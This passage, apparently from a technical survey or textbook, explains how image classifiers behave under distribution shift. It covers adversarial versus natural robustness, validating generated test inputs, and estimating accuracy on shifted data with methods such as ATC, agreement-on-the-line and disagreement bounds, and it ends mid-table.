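$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{held-out}}(f))$$

The function β is the line fitted to ordinary models. If the line predicts 69% accuracy for a model that scores 71%, the model's effective robustness is 2 percentage points.

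Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. A model's robustness to attacks was therefore almost no help in predicting whether it would do better on new photographs than its original test accuracy implied. Engstrom and colleagues later attributed most of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to images that people also recognise less readily, which makes a connection harder to find there. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts.

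One exception was a test in which a model had to classify a video frame and about 20 nearly identical neighbouring frames, and was scored on the frame it classified worst. Adversarially trained models scored an average of 6.7 points above the line on one dataset of this kind and 4.9 on another. This is the natural test most like an attack, because it also uses the worst case among small changes. Yet on the first dataset, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average than the same network with ordinary training, because their smaller loss of accuracy between frames did not make up for their lower starting accuracy.

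Another exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model scored 22.7 points above the line and 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. Adversarial training can reduce a network's reliance on fine texture, which may explain why it helps with paintings but not with new photographs.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. One model trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) similarly found that selecting training data carefully improved robustness more than increasing its volume.

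### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer work confirms that a model can be robust to natural shift without being robust to adversarial attack. CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text, handles many natural shifts well. *R-TPT* (2025) reports that small adversarial perturbations reduced the accuracy of one version of CLIP on ImageNet to 0.1%.

In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially fine-tuned. These versions did worse than ordinary CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker naming a different object. They also did worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, where they scored 34.17%.

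The ImageNet-A result may exaggerate the harm. Taori and colleagues found that, among models more accurate than ResNet-50, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues describe the models' ordinary accuracy as comparable, but a difference of a point or two could produce a large gap on ImageNet-A.

Wang and colleagues suggest why adversarial training sometimes helps under shift and sometimes hurts. They analysed a linear classifier with two features. The first always determines the label, and the second only tends to accompany it, as water tends to appear behind a water bird. When the second feature was only moderately common in the training data, adversarial training with a limit on the largest change to any one feature usually made the classifier rely on it less. When the two features almost always appeared together, the classifier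 relied on the second feature more, unless the first was easier to separate. They tested the theory on artificial data, so it is only a possible explanation for the results on photographs.

Adversarial training also changes which ordinary photographs a network gets right. Zhang and colleagues compared one pair of ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet validation images. Only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.3% of the images, and only the ordinary one was right on 10.0%. Blurring away fine detail corrected the ordinary network on about a third of the 4.3%, which they take as evidence that the detail had caused those errors. However, the ordinary network was already wrong on all of the 4.3%, so no change to those images could have lowered its accuracy on them. Two ordinary networks trained with different random seeds would also disagree on some images.

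Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of the images from the 4.3% but added a similar number of others. A shift too small to matter to people can therefore change which images a network gets wrong while leaving the total number of errors almost the same.

Worst-case search can go beyond tiny pixel changes. In *From Snow to Rain*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate realistic snow and rain on traffic signs, then searched its settings for the weather that caused the most errors. Training on those images gave better accuracy in snow and rain than ordinary adversarial training did. Choosing the weather at random took much less computation and worked nearly as well, with no statistically significant loss, so for this shift the kind of change mattered more than finding its worst case.

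## Deciding whether a generated test input is valid

Test generators sometimes produce images in which a person couldn't identify anything. Riccio and Tonella found that DeepXplore's lighting change turned some digit images almost completely white or black. If the network's prediction for a white rectangle differs from the label of the original image, the tool records a failure. But the white rectangle has no correct label, so this failure isn't evidence of how well the network will classify real digits.

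A generated image is valid only if a person can confidently label it. Validity is separate from realism and from whether the image keeps the label of the seed image it was generated from. If the seed is a photograph of the house number 5, a 5 in flat black and white is valid but unrealistic, while a convincing photograph of a bare wall is realistic but invalid because it shows no digit to label. A convincing photograph of a 6 is both valid and realistic, but its label has changed, so a tool that still expects "5" wrongly counts the network's correct answer of "6" as a failure.

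### Rebuilding the image

People can check all three properties, but slowly. Dola and colleagues automated the validity check with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that compress an image and then rebuild it:

1. The tester trains the VAE on the classifier's own training images. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, with some random variation. Its decoder rebuilds the image from that list.
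2. The tester runs each generated image through the VAE and measures how well the decoder rebuilds it.
3. If the match is worse than a set threshold, the tester rejects the image as invalid.

The latent vector is too short to store every pixel separately, so the VAE learns a compression suited to its training images. A VAE trained on handwritten digits will usually rebuild a new digit well and a picture of a shoe badly.

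In Dola and colleagues' version, the decoder predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each pixel, and the score is the probability of the original image under those predictions. This can make the check very strict. If the decoder predicts a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 for a background pixel, a value of 0.05 is five standard deviations away and sharply lowers the probability, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

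To set the threshold, they used an anomaly set, a collection of images that are certainly invalid for the task. For handwritten digits they chose small pictures of clothing. They then tried many thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which combines precision (the share of accepted images that are digits) and recall (the share of digits accepted):

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

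A threshold that accepts 98 of 100 digits and 10 of 100 pictures of clothing has a precision of 0.91, a recall of 0.98 and an F-measure of 0.94. The best thresholds reached F-measures of 0.99 for handwritten digits and 0.94 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as the anomaly set.

SelfOracle, another VAE-based validator, needs no anomaly set. It measures the reconstruction error on the training images and fits a gamma distribution (a skewed curve for positive quantities) to those errors. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 1%, and sets the threshold at the error that 1% of the fitted distribution exceeds. This threshold limits how often the validator rejects familiar images, but it may still accept many meaningless ones.

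An anomaly set gives some information about meaningless images, but the threshold then depends on the set chosen. Riccio and Tonella used celebrity portraits as the anomaly set for ImageNet. The VAE reconstructed many of the portraits well because they share edges, colours and textures with ImageNet photographs, so no threshold separated the two sets cleanly. A related problem is that a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher probability to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Dola and colleagues avoided this problem by not testing CIFAR-10 classifiers.

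### Unfamiliar but valid images

Both thresholds measure how familiar an image is, which is a poor substitute for validity when testing a model under distribution shift. A foggy street may look unlike anything in the training data and still be easy for a person to interpret. If the filter removes such images, the remaining tests resemble the data that the held-out set already covers.

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle to monitor a self-driving car. SelfOracle smooths the reconstruction errors over successive camera frames, so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm, and brings the car to a safe state if the smoothed error exceeds the threshold. Here, a high error means the driving network may fail, so a tester who discards high-error images may discard the conditions that most need testing.

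Riccio and Tonella suggest also training validators on images with imperceptible noise, so that the validators stop rejecting such images. A tester could do the same with fog or dim light, but would have to know in advance which changes to include.

### Coverage from rejected images

Dola and colleagues applied their validator to tests from DeepXplore, DeepConcolic and DLFuzz, which adds slight noise to a seed to cause errors and activate new neurons. The validator rejected 42% of the tests on average, and the rate varied greatly with the kind of change. For handwritten digits, it rejected over 90% of DeepXplore's images with a covered patch, but under 1% of those with small dark squares. It also rejected every DeepConcolic test.

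Rejected tests can still raise coverage. In one digit classifier with 52 neurons, the first 100 accepted tests from DeepXplore activated 36 neurons and the first 100 rejected tests activated 35. Together they activated 42, so adding the rejected tests raised neuron coverage from 69% to 81%. Another 100 accepted tests might also have raised it, so this example does not isolate the effect of invalidity. But a tester who looked only at coverage would credit the suite for images that the validator rejected as invalid.

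Across eight networks, three tools and four coverage criteria, the rejected tests reached at least as much coverage as the accepted ones in 72% of comparisons. A third of all the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no accepted tests, so its rejected tests always met this condition. Without DeepConcolic, the share is a little under 60%. In ordinary software, an invalid input usually runs only the code that checks inputs and reports errors. A classifier has no such separate part, so a meaningless image activates many of the same neurons as a real one.

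Dola and colleagues also added the VAE's score to DeepXplore's search objective, to find images that were both misclassified and similar to the training data. From 200 seeds per network, this produced more than five times as many accepted tests for handwritten digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. The average time per accepted test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. But the VAE was used both to guide the search and to decide which tests to accept, so these gains may not reflect what people would consider valid.

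PixelCNN++, another generative model, classified all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits as invalid, whereas the VAE had classified 36% to 46% as invalid for three classifiers and under 1% for the fourth.

### What people recognised

Riccio and Tonella compared both validators with human judgement, using images from five generators. Two of the generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, change pixels. Riccio and Tonella modified DeepXplore to test one network at a time. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into curves, moves the points that control them, and turns the result back into an image.

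Each generator made 100 misclassified images of handwritten digits, 100 of house numbers and 20 for ImageNet, except that DeepJanus made none for ImageNet because it had no suitable way to represent the photographs. All the seeds were meant to show a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. The team recruited 220 people online, and two of them judged each image. The table's results for human judgments leave out images on which the two judges disagreed about validity. The last column gives the share of valid images that kept the seed's label.

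| Dataset | Generator | Accepted by Dola's validator, SelfOracle | Valid to people | Label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 35%, 35% | 81% | 92% |
| | DLFuzz | 37%, 85% | 100% | 99% |
| | Sinvad | 97%, 100% | 100% | 58% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 90%, 100% | 99% | 54% |
| | DeepJanus | 97%, 100% | 100% | 93% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 51%, 99% | 77% | 79% |
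| | DLFuzz | 100%, 100% | 96% | 50% |
| | Sinvad | 100%, 100% | 90% | 9% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 99%, 100% | 81% | 46% |
| | DeepJanus | 0%, 1% | 61% | 9% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 100%, 100% | 90% | 94% |
| | DLFuzz | 100%, 100% | 100% | 95% |
| | Sinvad | 100%, 100% | 60% | 83% |
| | Feature Perturbations | 100%, 100% | 100% | 100% |

On average, the validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people on 78%, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. Both averages give each dataset equal weight, so the 80 ImageNet images, all of which the validators accepted, count as much as the 500 handwritten digits.

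That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because a rule that accepted every image would have matched people's judgments 88% of the time. Among the images on which both people agreed, Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 256, of which people could recognise 216. SelfOracle rejected 136, of which people could recognise 107. Of the 95 images that people called invalid, Dola and colleagues' validator caught 40 and SelfOracle caught 29. Most of the images that each validator discarded were therefore good tests, though a filter might be more useful with a generator that often produces static.

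The house-number images generated by DeepJanus are the clearest case of validators rejecting unfamiliar but valid images. They were black and white, while the training data consisted of colour photographs. The two validators accepted 0% and 1% of them, but people judged 61% to be valid. For handwritten digits, a slightly grey background was enough to get an image rejected, because every training image had a black background.

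The human results also weaken Dola and colleagues' conclusion about coverage. If people can read nearly all of DLFuzz's digits, some of the coverage that seemed to come from invalid inputs probably came from valid ones with faint noise. The two studies used different images, so the size of this effect is unknown.

On ImageNet, the validators had the opposite fault and accepted everything. Their VAEs had learned to reconstruct so many textures and shapes that they could also reconstruct Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. The evidence for Sinvad is thin, however, because the two people agreed on only 10 of its 20 images, and the 60% is six of those ten.

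A more recent validator uses human labels directly. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines several measures of how two images differ with active learning, in which a program chooses images for people to label and learns from their answers. The paper reports an average accuracy of 97%, at least 12.9% better than two earlier validators given the same amount of human effort. The validator can learn to accept fog if people label some foggy images as valid.

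### Pixels, generative models and editable drawings

Neither VAE validator checks whether the label has changed. People judged 90% of Sinvad's house-number images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. So only about eight of every 100 failures that Sinvad reported on these images were real errors. In most of the others, the generator had drawn a different digit.

Small pixel changes are the safest way to keep an image readable. People judged at least 96% of DLFuzz's images valid on every dataset. On house numbers, however, only half of the images kept their original label, possibly because these small photographs often include neighbouring digits and can be hard to read before any change. DeepXplore's larger changes made more images invalid. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the total distance from the seed image as well as the size of each step.

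Images made by changing pixels stay close to the originals, and few resemble anything a working camera would produce. Riccio and Tonella consider such changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use.

Generative models can produce images that differ from every seed, with new shapes, poses or backgrounds, but they give less control over the label. Sinvad adds a random amount to one number in the latent vector without checking that the result stays in the range seen during training. Feature Perturbations enforces that range, which may be why all its ImageNet images were valid and kept their label.

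Editable models, such as DeepJanus's curves, let the tester control shape directly. The curves worked well for handwritten digits, which are little more than curves themselves, but badly for house numbers, because they leave out colour and background. No such model exists for most photographs.

Riccio and Tonella propose combining the methods. A tester could sample new images from a generative model, filter them, and use them as seeds for small pixel changes. The new seeds would need reliable labels first.

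### Three generative models under one search

The five generators differed in both their search methods and how they made images. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared VAEs with generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models while keeping the search method the same. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, itself trained to detect generated images, classifies as real. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, here guided by a text description.

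The search starts from an image that the classifier labels as expected. It makes 25 variants by adding random noise to the latent vector, keeps the ten that come closest to an error, and combines and alters these to make the next 25. It measures closeness to an error by

$$\text{fitness} = p_{\text{expected}} - \max_{i \ne \text{expected}} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier's confidence in class *i*. If the classifier gives "pizza" 0.5 and its next choice 0.3, the fitness is 0.2. A negative value means that the classifier has changed its answer, and the search stops.

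The team then had 364 people judge the images, with two people judging each one. The table shows results for the larger of two step sizes. Each cell gives the number of images that people found valid and still in the expected class, out of all the failures the search reported.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
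| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

People confirmed only about a third of the 1,104 reported failures. In the rest, the image was invalid, its class had changed, or the two judges disagreed. Diffusion models did best on the more complex pictures but worst on digits, perhaps because they were originally trained on colour images. They also took one to two seconds per image, while the other models took milliseconds.

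The VAE's totals for ImageNet are low because it produced few usable starting images. The classifier recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bear images before the search began. The GAN and the diffusion model have a different weakness at this stage. Their starting images are new, so the expected label is the class the tester requested, and only the classifier under test confirms it. If the generator produces something else and the classifier mistakes it for the requested class, the search begins with a wrong label.

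With larger steps in the latent space, the share of valid teddy bear images rose for all three models, but the share of valid house number images from the diffusion model fell from 39% to 23%.

If testers cannot have every reported failure checked, they can ask people to judge a random sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, 370 images are enough to estimate the share of reported failures that are real errors to within about seven percentage points, at 95% confidence. The estimate applies only to the generator and classifier used in the test.

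### Generators from 2026

Newer generators try to keep the picture recognisable while they search. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tested a simple control for GANs called truncation, which moves each latent vector *w* towards the average vector $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi(w - \bar w)$$

With ψ = 1, nothing changes. With ψ = 0.6, a value 2 above the average becomes 1.2 above it. Two people judged whether each of 25 misclassified images per setting was a valid example of its intended class, so their answers also cover whether the label was preserved. For handwritten digits, the share they accepted rose from 44% without truncation to 80% at ψ = 0.6, then fell to 68% at ψ = 0.5. For CIFAR-10, it rose from 52% to 68% at ψ = 0.6.

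Each setting had only 25 images, so small differences between settings may be due to chance. The accepted images became more alike as ψ fell to 0.6 and below. Truncation makes images more typical of the training data, so it has the same drawback as a familiarity filter for testing under distribution shift.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that uses gradients instead of random search. HyNeA generates an image with a diffusion model, then adjusts a small network attached to that model until the classifier gives a chosen wrong answer, with a penalty for changing the original image too much. The table compares HyNeA with Mimicry, a GAN-based generator, and with the diffusion method from Maryam and colleagues' benchmark, all on ImageNet classes.

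| Generator | Label kept | Realism (0 to 1) | Judges unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 79% | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| Mimicry | 29% | 0.39 | 7.5% |
| Benchmark's diffusion method | 46% | 0.44 | 7.5% |

HyNeA's advantage was statistically significant, but the human study was small. Twenty people gave usable answers, and their agreement was only fair. They saw 20 images from HyNeA, 20 from Mimicry and four from the benchmark's method, which covered only two of the ten classes. Even with the best generator, about a fifth of the judgements did not confirm the original label.

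Another approach is to allow changes that alter the correct label and then relabel the image. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which changes one visual feature of a GAN-generated image at a time. For a classifier that looks for glasses, it might change the eyebrows, the lighting or the glasses themselves. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, determines whether the changed feature matters to the task. The image keeps its original label unless the feature matters, in which case the vision-language model labels the new image.

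Checking whether the change in an altered image is relevant to the label can also show what a classifier relies on. Chen and colleagues tested two glasses classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both with over 99% held-out accuracy. Some altered images sharply lowered a classifier's confidence. The change was irrelevant to glasses in 86 of 415 such images for the ResNet-50 and 113 of 168 for the vision transformer.

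The accuracy of the labels depends on the vision-language model. Chen and colleagues compared several such models with human answers. When labelling new images, most models agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, but they had more difficulty deciding whether a feature was relevant. The researchers report no human validity rate for Detect's images, but they found that the images stayed closer to their originals than Mimicry's did, with a structural similarity of 0.73 against 0.42 on the glasses task, where 1 means identical. The label still needs checking when two images are similar, because removing a pair of glasses changes few pixels but reverses the correct answer.

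## Estimating accuracy on shifted data

A list of failures from a test generator does not show how often a network will fail in use. To get a failure rate, a tester has to know how often each kind of input occurs and how often the network fails on it.

Bensalem and colleagues write the failure rate as a sum over the operational profile, the estimate of use introduced earlier:

$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_x O(x)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \ne y(x)]$$

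*O*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* under the profile, *f*(*x*) is the network's answer, and *y*(*x*) is the correct answer. The result equals the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508. Nobody can list every possible photograph, so testers group inputs into kinds and estimate how common each kind is.

### Weighting results by use

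Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on randomly taken German pictures of the two animals would be

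$$\tfrac{4}{7} \times 95\% + \tfrac{3}{7} \times 85\% = 90.7\%$$

Either tester could have reached this figure by weighting the result for each animal by its share in Germany, but the weighted estimate is less precise. The second tester has only 100 cats to represent more than half the population, so the standard error is 1.3 points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 pictures taken at random.

A correctly weighted average can still hide a dangerous failure. Wiesbrock imagines a train system that is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million, and the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which roughly meets the limit. But the system misses dark-skinned people at twice the permitted rate, so the tester must check the limit for each group.

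### Choosing which inputs to label

Developers often have plenty of unlabelled inputs from deployment but have to pay people to label them. Labelling a random sample gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but if the model is good, most of the labels only confirm correct answers. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) recommends sampling likely errors more often and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

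Suppose a network has classified 10,000 new photographs, 1,000 of them with low confidence. It is wrong on 30% of those 1,000 and on 1% of the other 9,000, so its overall error rate is 3.9%, but the tester does not know these rates. The table compares three ways of choosing 400 photographs to label.

| Photographs labelled | Errors found, on average | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
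| 400 at random | 16 | 1.0 points |
| 200 low-confidence, 200 others | 62 | 0.7 points |
| 380 low-confidence, 20 others | 114 | 2.0 points |

With the even split, the raw error rate is 62/400, or 15.5%, which is about four times too high. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's share of the photographs corrects this, giving 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1% = 3.9%. A random sample would need about 740 labels to match the precision of this weighted estimate. The most uneven split finds the most failures but gives the worst estimate. It includes only 20 high-confidence photographs, each representing 450 others, so a single error among them adds 4.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

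*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents DeepEST, a sampling method designed to find many failures while estimating accuracy. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) uses the network's internal features to choose a representative sample, and reports that this takes about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. *DeepSample* (2024) notes that PACE, which groups similar inputs and picks representatives of each group, does not guarantee an unbiased accuracy estimate.

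### The rule of three

For a safety-critical system, a developer may need to show that failures are extremely rare. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A failure-free test rules out a rate of *p* or more at 95% confidence if this probability is at most 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

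By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below Wiesbrock's limit of 1 in 100 million would take about 300 million.

Good systems will often fail such a test. A network that fails once in 20,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. A test that allows some failures rejects fewer good systems but needs more trials. By Wiesbrock's formula, about 315,000 trials are enough to keep both the risk of rejecting this network and the risk of accepting one that fails at the limit of 1 in 10,000 at 5%.

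The trials must be independent random draws from the operational profile. Thirty thousand frames from one drive would not qualify, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The result also holds only while the profile stays the same. If 1% of the trials are dusk photographs, a failure-free test of 30,000 trials includes about 300 of them, enough to show only that the failure rate at dusk is below 1%. If dusk photographs later make up 20% of inputs, the density-ratio bound described earlier raises the guaranteed limit on the overall failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 20 in 10,000.

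### Modelling the operating conditions

Wiesbrock mainly proposes a method for profiling complicated surroundings, using automatic train operation as the example. The tester lists what can appear in a scene, such as track sections, signals, weather and people, and divides each property into classes. Wind, for instance, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong. The tester must then assign a probability to each combination of classes. For example, if 3/7 of the pictures show dogs and a third of those dogs are black, then 1/7 show a black dog.

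The tester gives the overall frequency of each class and a simple function for each dependency between properties, for example that temperatures are higher in summer. An algorithm calculates the joint probabilities from these, so the tester doesn't need a table of every conditional probability, which would be impossible to maintain when many properties depend on each other. The tester can then draw new test cases at random from this probability model or use it to reweight old results.

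Reweighting is most reliable if the failure rate is the same throughout each class. Wiesbrock therefore advises subdividing the classes until this is likely, but concedes that doing so systematically is hardly possible. Every class that matters also needs test cases, and no class covers a condition that nobody anticipated. Simulation can supply rare scenes, but Bensalem and colleagues warn that photorealistic images are not necessarily realistic. A tester who uses simulated scenes has to check that the network behaves the same way on real ones.

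### Identical inputs with different labels

Labels for new data may arrive late or never, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from the inputs alone. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every classifier and every shift. To estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy, a tester must know enough about the shift to work out the label probabilities for the new inputs.

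Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease whenever a patient has a cough. In the test data, 20% of patients are sick, and a cough affects 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. The classifier is right about 90% of patients, and 26% of them have a cough. Some months later, half the patients have a cough. There are at least two possible explanations:

- The disease has become more common and its symptoms are unchanged, which is label shift. Half the patients are now sick, and accuracy is still 90%.
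- More people with coughs are coming to the clinic, but a patient with a cough is as likely to be sick as before, which is covariate shift. The classifier is right about 69% of patients with a cough and 97% of the others, so accuracy has fallen to 83%.

The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, and collecting more would only show more precisely that half the patients have a cough. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for classifiers that return several possible labels. It lists covariate shift, label shift and a bound on the joint density ratio among the assumptions that can make guarantees possible again.

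Importance weighting recalculates accuracy on the labelled test data after giving more weight to inputs that have become more common (*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). The method assumes covariate shift, so its estimate of 83% for the clinic is wrong if the disease itself has spread.

### Counting low-confidence answers

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen class. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence on the new inputs, but networks are often too confident on shifted data. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

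1. Measure the error rate on labelled held-out data. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Choose a threshold so that 10% of the held-out inputs have a confidence below it.
3. Count the new inputs below the same threshold. If there are 18%, predict an error rate of 18%, or 82% accuracy.

Some answers below the threshold are right and some above it are wrong, but on held-out data these two numbers are equal. ATC assumes that they stay equal after the shift. It would work for a network whose confidence falls below the threshold on dusk photographs about as often as the network makes errors on them, but it would miss errors made with high confidence.

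The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in Garg and colleagues' tests. They first rescaled each network's confidence to match its accuracy on held-out data. This version of ATC measures confidence by how concentrated the network's probabilities are across all classes. The middle column shows results for the method that estimates error as the rate at which two copies of a network disagree.

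| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement of two copies | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural shift | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shift | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| New subtypes of known classes (Entity-13) | 21.6 | 20.6 | 6.6 |
| New subtypes of known classes (Nonliving-26) | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

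ATC was usually the most accurate of the three, but it did badly when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes, such as new breeds of dog. An average error of 18 points is far too large for deciding whether to deploy a model.

Garg and colleagues also analysed a simple classifier that uses a true feature and a misleading cue. ATC estimates this classifier's accuracy exactly if only the link between the cue and the label changes, but overestimates it if the true feature becomes less pronounced in the new inputs.

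### Agreement between models

The two copies in the table differ only in the random choices made during training. According to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), such copies agree on unshifted data about as often as each is right. If they disagree on 12% of inputs, each copy's error rate is probably about 12%. This rule works on shifted data only if the same relation holds there, and it fails when the copies make the same mistakes.

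*Agreement-on-the-Line* offers a better way to use agreement. When neural networks' accuracy on shifted data is a linear function of their held-out accuracy, as described earlier, agreement between networks usually follows almost the same line. A tester can therefore fit the agreement line and use it to predict each network's accuracy on shifted data from its held-out accuracy.

For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the agreement line on the probit scale has a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. If a network has 95% held-out accuracy, the probit of its accuracy is 1.645, so the prediction is 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.192, or 88.3% accuracy. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4% for the same network.

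A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others on the shifted data, had average errors of 0.3 to 3.9 points on eight shifts where the agreement rates followed a clear line. On tissue images from a new hospital and wildlife photographs from new cameras, where they did not, the errors were about 5 points, compared with about 12 for ATC. Testers can see from a poor fit that they should not trust the estimate. For the tissue images, the agreement line had an R² of only 0.23.

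The method needs at least three networks, but these can be copies saved at different stages of one training run. Estimates from such copies had average errors of 2.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to large pretrained models. The agreement and accuracy lines do not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests. Without labels, a tester can check whether agreement follows a line but has to assume that accuracy follows the same one.

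### A bound from disagreement

For a safety decision, overestimating accuracy is usually worse than underestimating it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that three earlier estimators usually overestimated accuracy, and by more when true accuracy was lower. They therefore proposed an upper bound on error.

Their method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. If $D_S$ and $D_T$ are the shares of source and target inputs on which the two disagree, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

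$$\text{err}_T \le \text{err}_S + (D_T - D_S) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

where $\text{err}_S$ is the measured source error, $n_S$ is the number of labelled source inputs and $n_T$ the number of unlabelled target inputs. Suppose the model has 5% held-out error, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 20% of target inputs. With 10,000 inputs from each, the sampling term is 2.7 points at 95% confidence. The target error is then at most 5 + 18 + 2.7 = 25.7%, so accuracy is at least 74.3%.

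The bound assumes that the model's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound, so the bound is only as plausible as the assumption. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that it is plausible because they train the critic to disagree with the model as much as possible on the target data, whereas nobody chose the true labels to make the model fail. Their critic is a linear classifier that uses the model's features. They report that the bound held in effectively all their tests, including some where accuracy fell by as much as 70%, and that the few violations involved one type of learned features.

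The critic may find less disagreement than it could, which would make the bound on error too low. Training cannot maximise the number of disagreements because a count has no useful gradient, so it uses a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that a critic can do perfectly on the earlier substitutes without reaching the greatest possible disagreement. Their own substitute found more disagreement in almost 80% of the cases they tested. Rosenfeld and Garg checked their bound against real labels, but it has a smaller safety margin on new shifts than a fully trained critic would give.

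### ODP-Bench

Most of these methods were first tested on a few popular datasets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it calculated the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Shifted data | ATC | Agreement on the line | Effective methods, of ten |
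|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, synthetic corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Hair colour, blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays, sick women only | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

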